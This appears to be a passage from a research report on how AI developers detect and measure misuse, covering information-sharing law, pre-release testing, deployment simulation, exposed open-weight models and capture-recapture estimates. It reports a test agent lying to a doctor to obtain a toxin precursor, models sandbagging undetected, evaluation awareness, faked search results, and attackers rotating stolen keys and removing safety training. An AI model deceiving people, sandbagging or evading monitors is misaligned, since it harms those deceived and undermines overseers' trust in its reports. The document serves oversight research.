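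The Forum argues for narrow triggers because too many minor reports could make the important ones harder to find. It represents companies that would have to do the reporting, but the volume of misuse cases partly supports its argument. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and no agency could do much with a separate notice about each. A regulator could learn more from periodic totals by type of misuse, with full reports on only the most serious cases. None of the three laws requires developers to publish such totals.

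The most direct official guidance on everyday misuse is voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The draft advises developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk before release, collect and respond to evidence of misuse afterwards, and be open about how they manage the risk. It covers cases well below the legal thresholds, but developers face no deadline or fine if they ignore it.

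### Why companies hold back

Companies fear that sharing information will get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies when they exchange technical signs of cyberattacks with one another or with the government. It lapsed briefly in September 2025. Some companies said they would keep sharing, while others declined to commit, according to FDD (2026).

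Congress has since extended the law for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protection to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

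Renewing the law would only partly help AI developers. It covers threats to information systems, so it would protect a company that shared a malware domain, but it would be much harder to apply to a romance scammer's messages or a suspicious question about toxins. ANCHOR-CI, a new council for government and industry, doesn't provide the missing protection either. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the council's charter leaves out the legal protections that its predecessor gave participants.

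Competition law particularly worries developers because they are rivals. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak is unlikely to harm customers, but if six companies agreed on whom to refuse or which features to withhold, a regulator could suspect a boycott or a cartel. Export controls may also restrict what a company can tell a foreign partner about a dangerous capability. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on both. Until then, the Forum's written list of permitted uses gives its members some evidence that they are cooperating on safety and not on business.

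Privacy law restricts sharing the most useful material. In Europe, an email address is personal data even if it belongs to a fraudster, so a company needs a legal basis for passing it on. Preventing fraud can be one, but it doesn't justify sending a partner months of unrelated conversations. The 2015 American law similarly requires companies to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. Developers can often comply by sharing a pattern first and identifying an account only if the recipient finds a match, which protects bystanders but adds delay.

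Companies also worry about publicity. A report to an agency may become public under freedom-of-information laws, and a headline about a bioweapons request may hurt the company that found the request more than a company that never looked for misuse. California exempts its incident reports from the state's public-records law, and Meserole wants federal agencies to explain when they would have to disclose information that companies volunteer.

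The Forum goes further and argues that taking part in a sharing scheme shouldn't expose a company to reporting duties, because companies would share less if it did. This is sound for near misses and partly confirmed suspicions. But if the exemption also covered events that the law already requires companies to report, a developer could keep a serious incident from regulators by telling its competitors about it first.

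## Laboratory evaluation and how well it predicts real use

OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its biology classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio reported this within days, and OpenAI sent back a version that refused all of these requests.

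Customers could not have reported the weakness, because they didn't have the model yet. OpenAI would also have struggled to find it in its logs after release. The versions with full safeguards blocked every such request, so the weakness mattered only if someone got past the classifiers or had permission to work without them.

### Four kinds of test

Unlike red teaming, most laboratory evaluations give each model the same tasks under the same conditions, so that the results are comparable.

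| Test | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Can the model do the dangerous work? | Whether a person could make use of its answers |
| Human uplift trial | Do people with the model do better than people without it? | Whether safeguards would have stopped them |
| Refusal benchmark | Does the model turn down harmful requests? | Whether its help would have been any good |
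| Safeguard test | How much effort does it take to get past the protections? | Whether anyone will make that effort |

SecureBio's virology test consists of difficult questions about research and laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% with its biology classifiers off, compared with 21.6% for the typical expert. SecureBio counted only the questions that the model answered, so the score measures the model's capability rather than what a customer would get from it.

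A high score doesn't mean that a beginner could do the work, so researchers also run trials with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five practical tasks, which together resemble one genetic-engineering workflow. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a group that could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, or a group that had only the internet. They blocked email and messaging apps, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would therefore be due to the models.

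Such trials are expensive, and even a large one can miss a moderate effect. If the groups were equal in size and a fifth of the internet group completed a task, the other group would have to succeed about twice as often for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) avoided the cost of a laboratory by giving 57 novices tasks they could do on a computer. This kind of trial can cover more subjects, but it can't test whether someone who understands the instructions could keep a cell culture alive.

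Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, built a refusal benchmark for phone-use agents, AI systems that read a phone's screen and tap and type for the user. They started with 144 tasks taken from real violations that authorities and news media had disclosed, such as mass-reporting a rival's posts, and expanded them to 1,381 requests across 27 apps. Three open-weight models refused none of the requests, and another refused 2.2%.

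Sun and colleagues also ran 50 of the tasks on real phones to test whether models could complete the tasks they agreed to do. Five models completed 68.8% of them on average. One small open-weight model completed 39 of the 50 and took about 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for people doing the same tasks by hand.

Safeguard tests measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between one generation of models and a later one.

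### Measuring a danger before anyone exploits it

A developer's logs record only what people have tried. Laboratory testers can measure dangers that no criminal has thought of yet, because they can play the malicious user themselves and remove the usual obstacles, for example by turning off classifiers or giving the model tools it would normally lack.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the "Critical" level for computer security on OpenAI's own scale. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing the model on 3 September, without waiting for an attacker to demonstrate the ability.

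In one run of the phone experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, deceived an online doctor into writing a prescription, and bought a drug containing an ingredient for a highly toxic substance. Sun and colleagues believe this is the first documented case of an AI agent obtaining such material. The purchase was real, but the researchers had asked for it, so it isn't evidence that poisoners use phone agents.

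Safeguards left on during testing can distort measurements of what a model can do. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a separate test of long tasks, Fable refused about 35% and handed them over to the older Opus 4.8, sometimes halfway through. A score that includes those tasks mixes two models' abilities and would underestimate what an attacker could do with Fable after getting past the safeguards.

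### Where tests and real use diverge

Many test sets are too narrow to measure what developers most want to know. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models with strong safety training, on a leading misuse dataset. The models answered more than 99.9% of the questions, most of which were close to misuse in subject but broke no provider's policy. The dataset is therefore almost useless for comparing safeguards, because a model with excellent safeguards and a model with none could both answer nearly every question.

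A test's format can also be too narrow. When Sun and colleagues asked the small open-weight model whether instructions were harmful, it recognised 68.8% of the harmful ones, but it carried out almost all of them when they came as tasks. A test that only asked questions in a chat window would have made the model look much more cautious than it was when using a phone.

Test prompts are also often unrepresentative, sometimes on purpose. OpenAI builds its "Challenging Prompts" benchmarks from real conversations in which its models responded badly, because easy prompts no longer show which models are better. GPT-5.4 gave a prohibited response to 5.7% of the challenging prompts about hate. OpenAI later found prohibited hateful content in 0.039% of responses in ordinary ChatGPT use, so treating the test result as a forecast would have overstated the rate by a factor of almost 150.

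Test results and real use don't always move together. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing more than doubled, while the rate in real use fell by almost half. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had a failure rate of 0.0% on difficult prompts about extremism, but extremist content in real responses rose more than fivefold between the two models.

Models can also detect tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes results less trustworthy if a model behaves better when it detects a possible test. Suppose a model identifies 40% of test requests as tests and refuses all of them, but refuses only 90% of other requests. It will refuse 94% of requests in the laboratory and 90% in real use, so the test will show a failure rate of 6% instead of 10%. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately answering badly. OpenAI found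 that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, at least when instructed to.

AI models can usually recognise a test easily. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete exchanges and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the exchanges in each of six groups of conventional tests, and wrongly labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests. The tests had obvious identifying features, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled were homework or people trying out the model.

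A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily consider the possibility unprompted, or act on it. Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in automated audits, using tools that read the model's internal states. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It published little about how far the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without those details, readers can't correct the audit results for this effect. Most research on test awareness also concerns what models do on their own initiative. Far less is known about whether a model refuses a would-be criminal more often when it suspects a test.

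### How deployment simulation works

Developers can make tests more realistic by taking the prompts from real use. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that it had started to replay past ChatGPT conversations with unreleased models, a method it calls deployment simulation.

OpenAI tests unreleased models on real conversations that users have had with its current model. It picks recent conversations at random, removes information that could identify the user, and deletes everything after the user's latest message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. For example, if a user spent ten minutes complaining about a neighbour and then asked for a post that would humiliate him, the unreleased model might write the post, tone it down or refuse.

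OpenAI next runs an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of bad behaviour that it hasn't seen before. For each kind it already tracks, another model reads every reply with a fixed set of instructions and decides whether it qualifies. The share that qualifies is the forecast. A small correction keeps the forecast above zero even if nothing turns up:

forecast rate = (number of bad replies + ½) / (number of replies + 1)

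If 31 of 200,000 replies contained harassment, the forecast would be about 15.7 per 100,000. After the release, OpenAI applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the observed rate with the forecast. A conventional test score can't be proved wrong this way because it doesn't predict how often a behavior will occur.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, of which 11 concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other 9 are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a search result.

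The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest part of the study because the researchers registered them before seeing the results. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the outcomes were already available.

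### How good the forecasts were

Deployment simulation was best at predicting large changes. The comparison with the difficult prompts covered nine content categories over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). The gap was smaller over all 27 cases, where the simulation was correct in 20 (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%).

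Thirteen cases is a small sample, and only four come from GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were in extremism, where no model failed the test, so the prompts predicted no change. This is a weakness of that test set, but a few harder prompts about extremism might fix it.

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers converted the difficult-prompt scores into rates based on how scores related to real use for earlier models.

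| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Simulation's forecast | Estimate from difficult prompts | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | none | 35.2 |

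Some forecasts were very close, and across the models the typical error was a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been only about three times too low.

The simulation came closer to the actual rate than simply assuming the previous model's rate would hold in 11 of the 20 categories, but the researchers found no overall gain when they scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the actual count (p = 0.66). Their published figures imply much the same for the 11 content categories alone. The simulation did better in seven of those, but it underestimated harassment so badly that the two methods' total scores were almost equal.

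Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a fair defence of the method, but it's less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Nobody knows in advance which categories will change, so the developer can't trust the simulation only for those.

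The largest errors may be fixable. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, they still got the wrong rates, so differences between the simulated setting and the real one probably caused the errors. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The researchers also found two mistakes in their analysis after seeing the results. Both had favoured the simulation, and correcting them reduced the number of categories in which it outperformed the difficult prompts from eight out of nine to six. Companies rarely publish corrections that make their own method look worse, so these make the rest of the study easier to believe.

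### Events too rare to sample

A simulation can find only what occurs in the conversations it replays. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations and the developer replays *n* of them, then

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A simulation of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations, or about one in 33,000. If the failure occurs once in a million conversations, the chance is only about 10%, but it would still happen about 100 times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

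An auditor may overlook one strange reply among 100,000, or dismiss it as a fluke. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of bad behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds that occurred at a rate above about 0.003%. They found none in GPT-5.4 above that rate.

OpenAI puts the practical limit of simulation at one case in 200,000 messages for behaviour it already tracks. The most dangerous misuse may well be rarer. A developer would have to replay 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million failure. Sampling risky conversations more heavily would reduce that number, but the developer would first need some idea of which conversations are risky. OpenAI therefore treats simulation as a supplement to red teaming and specialised tests.

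### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so OpenAI tested whether they could use public data instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Newer models wrote a new final reply for each conversation, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates of bad behaviour in these replies with those in real ChatGPT use.

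The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough to separate a common problem from a rare one, since the rates ranged over a factor of 10,000. It is often too rough to show whether a problem is getting worse, because many rates change by less than a factor of three between models. Estimates based on WildChat correctly showed which of two models had the lower rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

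The errors were about 37 times larger in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. This figure and the average of three must use different measures, because errors that large would make an ordinary average much higher. Still, it is clear enough that WildChat works badly for agentic tasks. People now give models long jobs that involve files, searches and other tools, and WildChat contains little like that. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were just a greeting.

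WildChat also probably underrepresents misuse, because everyone in it agreed to have their chats published, and someone planning a fraud is less likely to agree to that. OpenAI could check the estimates only for its own models, so nobody knows whether they would be as close for Claude or Gemini.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. An unreleased model that could really send emails or delete files during a test might cause the harm the test was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools, and gives it a copy of the code the agent was working on and a record of the tools' past responses. With these aids, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

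Later results were less encouraging. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used it to replay 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks in simulation. OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning mentioned the session might be a test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original ones. Part of this gap may reflect differences between models, since the original sessions came from several older ones. Simulations of ordinary chats with GPT-5.2 had been almost indistinguishable from real use, but that realism may not carry over fully to agents.

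Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor. These counts provide little evidence about misuse by criminals, because the only users were OpenAI's employees.

### What the simulation can't say about attackers

The ChatGPT study covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, the coding tool Codex and everything sent through the API. Someone who wants to hide misuse can choose a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing, and anyone running thousands of automated requests would naturally use the API. The study's rates may therefore be wrong for misuse of OpenAI's models as a whole, even if they are accurate for the conversations it included.

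The figures also measure the model's behavior rather than what people are trying to do. A drop in "violent wrongdoing" means that fewer replies helped with violent crime, but just as many people can still be asking for that help. The graders judged only the model's last reply in each conversation, and a polished work report contains nothing prohibited, so a campaign like the Russian one in Latin America would barely affect the figures.

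Attackers also adapt to the replies they get. A simulation stops after one new reply, and the user's earlier messages were all responses to the older model, so it doesn't show how the user would react to the new one. For example, a replay of the Iranian user's first, openly malicious requests would have counted the refusals as successes for the safeguards. It would have missed the later attempt, in which the user split the task into smaller requests, because the user hadn't written them yet.

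A better model can also bring new kinds of misuse. People don't ask for help they know a model can't give, so a weak model's traffic will contain few requests that only a much stronger one could fulfil. Old conversations would therefore be least useful for forecasting misuse after a sudden jump in capability, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after such a jump.

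## Coverage, speed and reliability compared

No source of evidence does well on coverage, speed and reliability at once. The table rates each source on all three and gives the main reason for each rating.

| Source | Coverage | Timeliness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Medium to high: classifiers can score every conversation on the developer's own service | High: a classifier can act during the conversation | Low for a raw flag, because most are wrong; medium after human review |
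| Analysis of usage patterns | Medium: analysts need stored conversations and often use a sample | Medium: they mostly look back at past activity | Medium: good at revealing coordination, poor at measuring prevalence |
| Threat intelligence | Low: an operation enters only after someone finds a lead | Low to medium: linking accounts takes time, and publication can take months | High for what an account did, lower for who ran it |
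| Red teaming | None for actual misuse: testers make the attempts themselves | High: testers can work before release | High when an attack succeeds, low when a search finds nothing |
| Outside reports | Medium: they include private copies of models and harm after the chat, but only what people notice | Mixed: hours for public posts, months for police evidence | Medium: good on the harm, poor on which model contributed |
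| Sharing between companies and governments | Medium: it joins up parts of an operation, but many companies don't take part | High for technical indicators, low for case files that raise legal questions | No better than the original finding |
| Laboratory evaluation | None for actual misuse, though it includes dangers that nobody has tried | High: results can come before release | High for what a model can do, low for how often people will abuse it |

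The ratings apply to misuse as a whole, and a source may do much better or worse on a particular kind of harm. For instance, outside reports cover sexualised images on a public platform well, but they rarely reveal that someone used a model to polish a phishing email.

### Blind spots that sources share

Trust and safety teams have the best coverage because their classifiers run on the service itself. Pattern analysts and threat investigators mostly work from the same logs. They notice things that reviewers miss, but they extend coverage to few additional people.

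Combining sources helps most when they miss different cases. If three sources each miss 30% of misuse and their misses are independent, all three together miss only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all miss the same 30%, the second and third sources add no coverage.

Private use of open-weight models is probably the largest gap of this kind, because it does not appear in the developer's logs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's code of practice acknowledges that these models are hard to monitor after release. The code encourages their developers to focus on earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the models.

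Customers with zero-data-retention agreements are also partly hidden from developers. If a victim complains six months after the misuse, investigators have no stored conversation to search. Most of these customers are presumably ordinary businesses, so they may account for little misuse, but a thief who steals one of their access keys gets the same privacy.

Stolen keys cause a different problem, because the developer may have a complete record of the misuse under the wrong customer's name. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model and bills the customer for it. Anthropic describes criminals who steal keys to resell them, to get free computing, or to make their activity look like the owner's. One hacktivist rotated between stolen keys so that his requests blended in with the legitimate customers' requests. A reviewer who opened such an account would find months of normal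 business use, which is usually a good reason to dismiss a flag.

A developer can also miss abuse that nobody has thought to look for. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily propaganda for a radio station. Most of it read like a local journalist's work. Anthropic found the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian mercenaries. A classifier trained mainly on fake social media accounts might well have missed a station's scripts and employment contracts.

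Language can hide misuse in the same way. A reviewer who doesn't know a language may not recognise a local slur or a coded offer of drugs, and a classifier trained on few examples will probably do no better. If the red teamers don't speak the language either, their tests won't find the gap. Researchers outside the companies have the same difficulty, since they have to choose which words to search for.

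### Measuring the use of open-weight models

Researchers have scanned the internet for open-weight models to try to measure what developers can't see. Many people run these models with Ollama, a free program that normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't ask for a password by default.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) adds that just over 30% were in China. The total is much higher than the number available on any one day. More than a third of the computers appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Nearly half of the computers ran models advertised as able to use tools, such as running code, which makes them more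 useful to an attacker.

At least 201 of the computers, about 0.1% of the total, ran standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could read only the instructions that the software revealed. The owner of an uncensored model isn't necessarily a criminal. The figures also cover only exposed computers, so they wouldn't include a careful criminal who keeps a model on a private one.

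*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) used four decoys that imitated Ollama to find out what strangers do with exposed models. Over 84 days, from June to September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests only asked which models or software version the computer had. Another 56,063 tried to use a model, and more than half of those contained simple arithmetic, probably to check that the model worked.

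The researchers counted only 19 clearly harmful prompts, such as a request for a methamphetamine recipe. Some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software on the computer. There were also 501 requests to download models whose makers had modified them not to refuse requests.

The low count is some evidence that criminals don't yet use strangers' models on a large scale. But the decoys had no real model behind them and gave fixed or very simple answers, so a scammer who asked for a convincing email would have realised within one reply that something was wrong and gone elsewhere. We also can't infer much from the low count about people who run their own copies.

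10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, and 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run at home. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies. Removing an original doesn't remove the model, because other accounts, and often other sites, still offer it.

Making these models has also become much easier. Before November 2025, people published about 89 new original models a month. After the release of a tool that removes refusals with a single command, the average rose to about 338. The number of applications built on uncensored models had started to climb several months earlier, when the models became easier to install, so use seems to depend more on ease of installation than on how many models are available.

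10a Labs found 1,643 of these applications on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. The purpose of the rest was ambiguous. All 1,643 applications had a little over 11,600 stars (similar to bookmarks) in total, or about seven each. Many of them may therefore have few users, although popular criminal tools don't have to be on GitHub.

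An earlier paper, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified 11,598 uncensored models, far more than the later count, but its total included compressed copies and models that never had safeguards. One was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model with more than 19 million downloads. Most of those downloads could have been legitimate, so the figure doesn't show how much criminal use there was.

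The same researchers came closer to measuring use by tracing 52 web applications to uncensored models. One of the services reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, the team found 32 listings related to such models, mostly for erotic roleplay, malicious code and hacking. Experienced forum members also taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots.

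The clearest evidence of widespread criminal use concerns images. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These images are themselves evidence of a crime, and hotlines and police can collect them. A fraudulent email written with a private model, however, looks like any other email.

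### Estimating what two sources both miss

Developers could estimate the total number of misuse operations by applying capture-recapture to two lists of them. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose that monitoring finds 400 operations in a year, outside reports find 50, and 20 appear in both. All the operation counts in this example are illustrative. Monitoring found 20 of the 50 operations that outsiders reported, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all operations, then

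estimated total = 400 × 50 / 20 = 1,000

| | In outside reports | Not in outside reports |
|---|---|---|
| In monitoring | 20 | 380 |
| Not in monitoring | 30 | 570 (estimated) |

The two lists contain 430 different operations, so an estimated 570 are on neither.

With only 20 matches, chance alone makes this estimate quite uncertain. Epidemiologists use an adjusted formula for small numbers, which appears in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*:

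(400 + 1) × (50 + 1) / (20 + 1) − 1 ≈ 973

The corresponding 95% range is about 670 to 1,280. Even that range is valid only if the lists cover the same population, staff match cases correctly, the lists are independent, and every operation has the same chance of appearing on a given list.

Matching is hard because companies often give the same group different names. If staff failed to recognise five of the 20 shared operations, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to about 1,333.

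Tips have the opposite effect. Suppose that ten of the 20 shared operations are on the developer's list only because outsiders reported them. Monitoring would have found 390 operations without help, ten of which outsiders also found:

390 × 50 / 10 = 1,950

The original estimate was therefore about half what it should have been. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls such cases "precaptured" because one source has passed them to another. Precaptured cases provide no information about how many cases both sources missed. In one of the paper's simulations, the true total was 200,000, but a standard calculation that ignored referrals gave 154,400.

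Careless operators can make the estimate too low even without tips. A scammer who reuses the same message thousands of times is easier for both the developer and the victims to notice. The cases both find are then mostly easy ones, so monitoring looks better at finding difficult cases than it is.

The estimate can also be too high if the two sources watch different populations. For example, monitoring might be better at finding text scams, while outsiders mostly report abusive images:

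| Type of operation | Monitoring | Outside reports | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text scams | 360 | 20 | 12 | 600 |
| Abusive images | 40 | 30 | 8 | 150 |
| Separate estimates added together | 400 | 50 | 20 | 750 |

The combined lists still have 400, 50 and 20 operations, but estimating the two types separately gives a total of 750, not 1,000. The extra 250 in the simple calculation came from a difference in what the sources watch, not from hidden misuse. Separating the types helps only if the developer knows which differences matter. If neither source can find a certain kind of operation, such as quiet fraud with a private model, the developer can't estimate how common it is from these lists.

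With a third list, analysts can check whether two of the sources depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three for this reason. Governments have also used the method to estimate the extent of hidden crimes. In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2019) describes how he used six lists to estimate that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery. When he later reexamined the method, a small proportion of the possible models produced rather different estimates.

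Using more lists doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Jones and colleagues applied the method to three official lists of people in England with serious drug problems. Four models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The researchers couldn't tell from the statistics which was right, so they needed to know how people moved between treatment, arrest and probation.

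To try this, a developer would need to record where each lead came from. It could then exclude cases that began with a tip and calculate what share of the remaining outside reports its own monitoring had also found. That share would be useful even if nobody trusted the estimated total.

### Where the time goes

Someone starts to abuse a model, the developer receives a first signal, staff ban the account, engineers change a safeguard, and the company may publish the case. The causes of delay differ between these stages, as do the people who remain at risk.

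| Interval | What can lengthen it | Who remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start of abuse to first signal | Requests that look ordinary, or a stolen identity | The abuser's targets |
| First signal to ban | A review queue, or a search for linked accounts | The abuser's targets |
| Ban to changed safeguard | Training and testing a new classifier | Targets of other people who use the same method |
| Ban to publication | Checking evidence, protecting victims, or waiting for the next report | People whom other companies could protect if they knew |

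Classifiers can shorten the first interval to seconds, but only for abuse they recognise. Investigators may lengthen the second interval because, if the developer bans the first account at once, the operator may abandon the others before anyone has found them. Waiting lets investigators learn more about the operation but leaves the victims exposed.

The stolen-key cases show how much harm can occur in the early stages. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group took an API key from one victim and used it for roughly three weeks to attack others, breaking into a French retail chain and probing a digital identity company. Anthropic gives the total duration but not the date of the first signal, so it isn't clear whether most of the delay came before or after someone noticed the misuse.

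Three weeks is much longer than an attack can take. In another of the group's break-ins, the attackers went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Even if the developer had cut off the key within a day, the attackers would have had time for eight attacks of that length. A hacktivist who targeted European political organisations used stolen keys for a month. He pursued 42 targets and got inside at least 14.

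Influence operations usually need more time to do damage, so developers have a better chance of stopping them early. The operators may use a model to plan a campaign and write its material before they post anything. Anthropic says it disrupted several operations before they built an audience. A social media company normally sees a campaign only once the posts are circulating, but it can then measure the reaction, which Anthropic can't see in its own logs.

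The wait for publication is often much longer. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers disruptions from December 2025 to August 2026, so the oldest were about nine months old when it appeared. In September 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group observed malware that, while running, prompted Gemini to write part of its code. Google described it publicly in February 2026, about five months later. Other developers could have used an earlier warning to look for similar requests.

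Even when a report is published late, some organizations may have had an earlier warning. Anthropic says it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. But developers outside those channels, and academics who might have tested for the same weakness, had to wait for the report.

Laboratory evaluation and red teaming lose much of their speed advantage after a model is released, because developers can't write a test that copies a new kind of abuse until another source has discovered it.

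### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services grade a source separately from its claim, because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. In the Admiralty code, which NATO members use, a letter from A to E rates the source, from completely reliable to unreliable. A number from 1 to 5 rates the claim, from confirmed by independent sources to improbable. F and 6 mean there is no basis for a judgment.

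SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, recommends the same separation for threat intelligence. It points out that MISP, a widely used program for sharing threat data, already includes the code as a set of labels.

This is useful for judging criminals' claims about their own tools. The sellers of Xanthorox said it was an independent AI model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models and open-source software. An analyst might rate the sellers E and their claim 5. An analyst who believed them would have classed the misuse as open-weight misuse that developers cannot see, even though some of the evidence was in commercial developers' logs.

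An honest source can also be wrong. According to Anthropic, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another model. A customer who honestly told the police he had used Claude would have led them to the wrong company.

Company reports usually need more than one grade, because a single label of "reliable" would hide differences between their claims. OpenAI could read what a Russian-speaking malware developer had asked ChatGPT to do, but it couldn't independently verify what he did elsewhere. Its account of his requests might get a 2, for "probably true", while a claim about how many computers his malware infected would have been a 6, for "truth cannot be judged".

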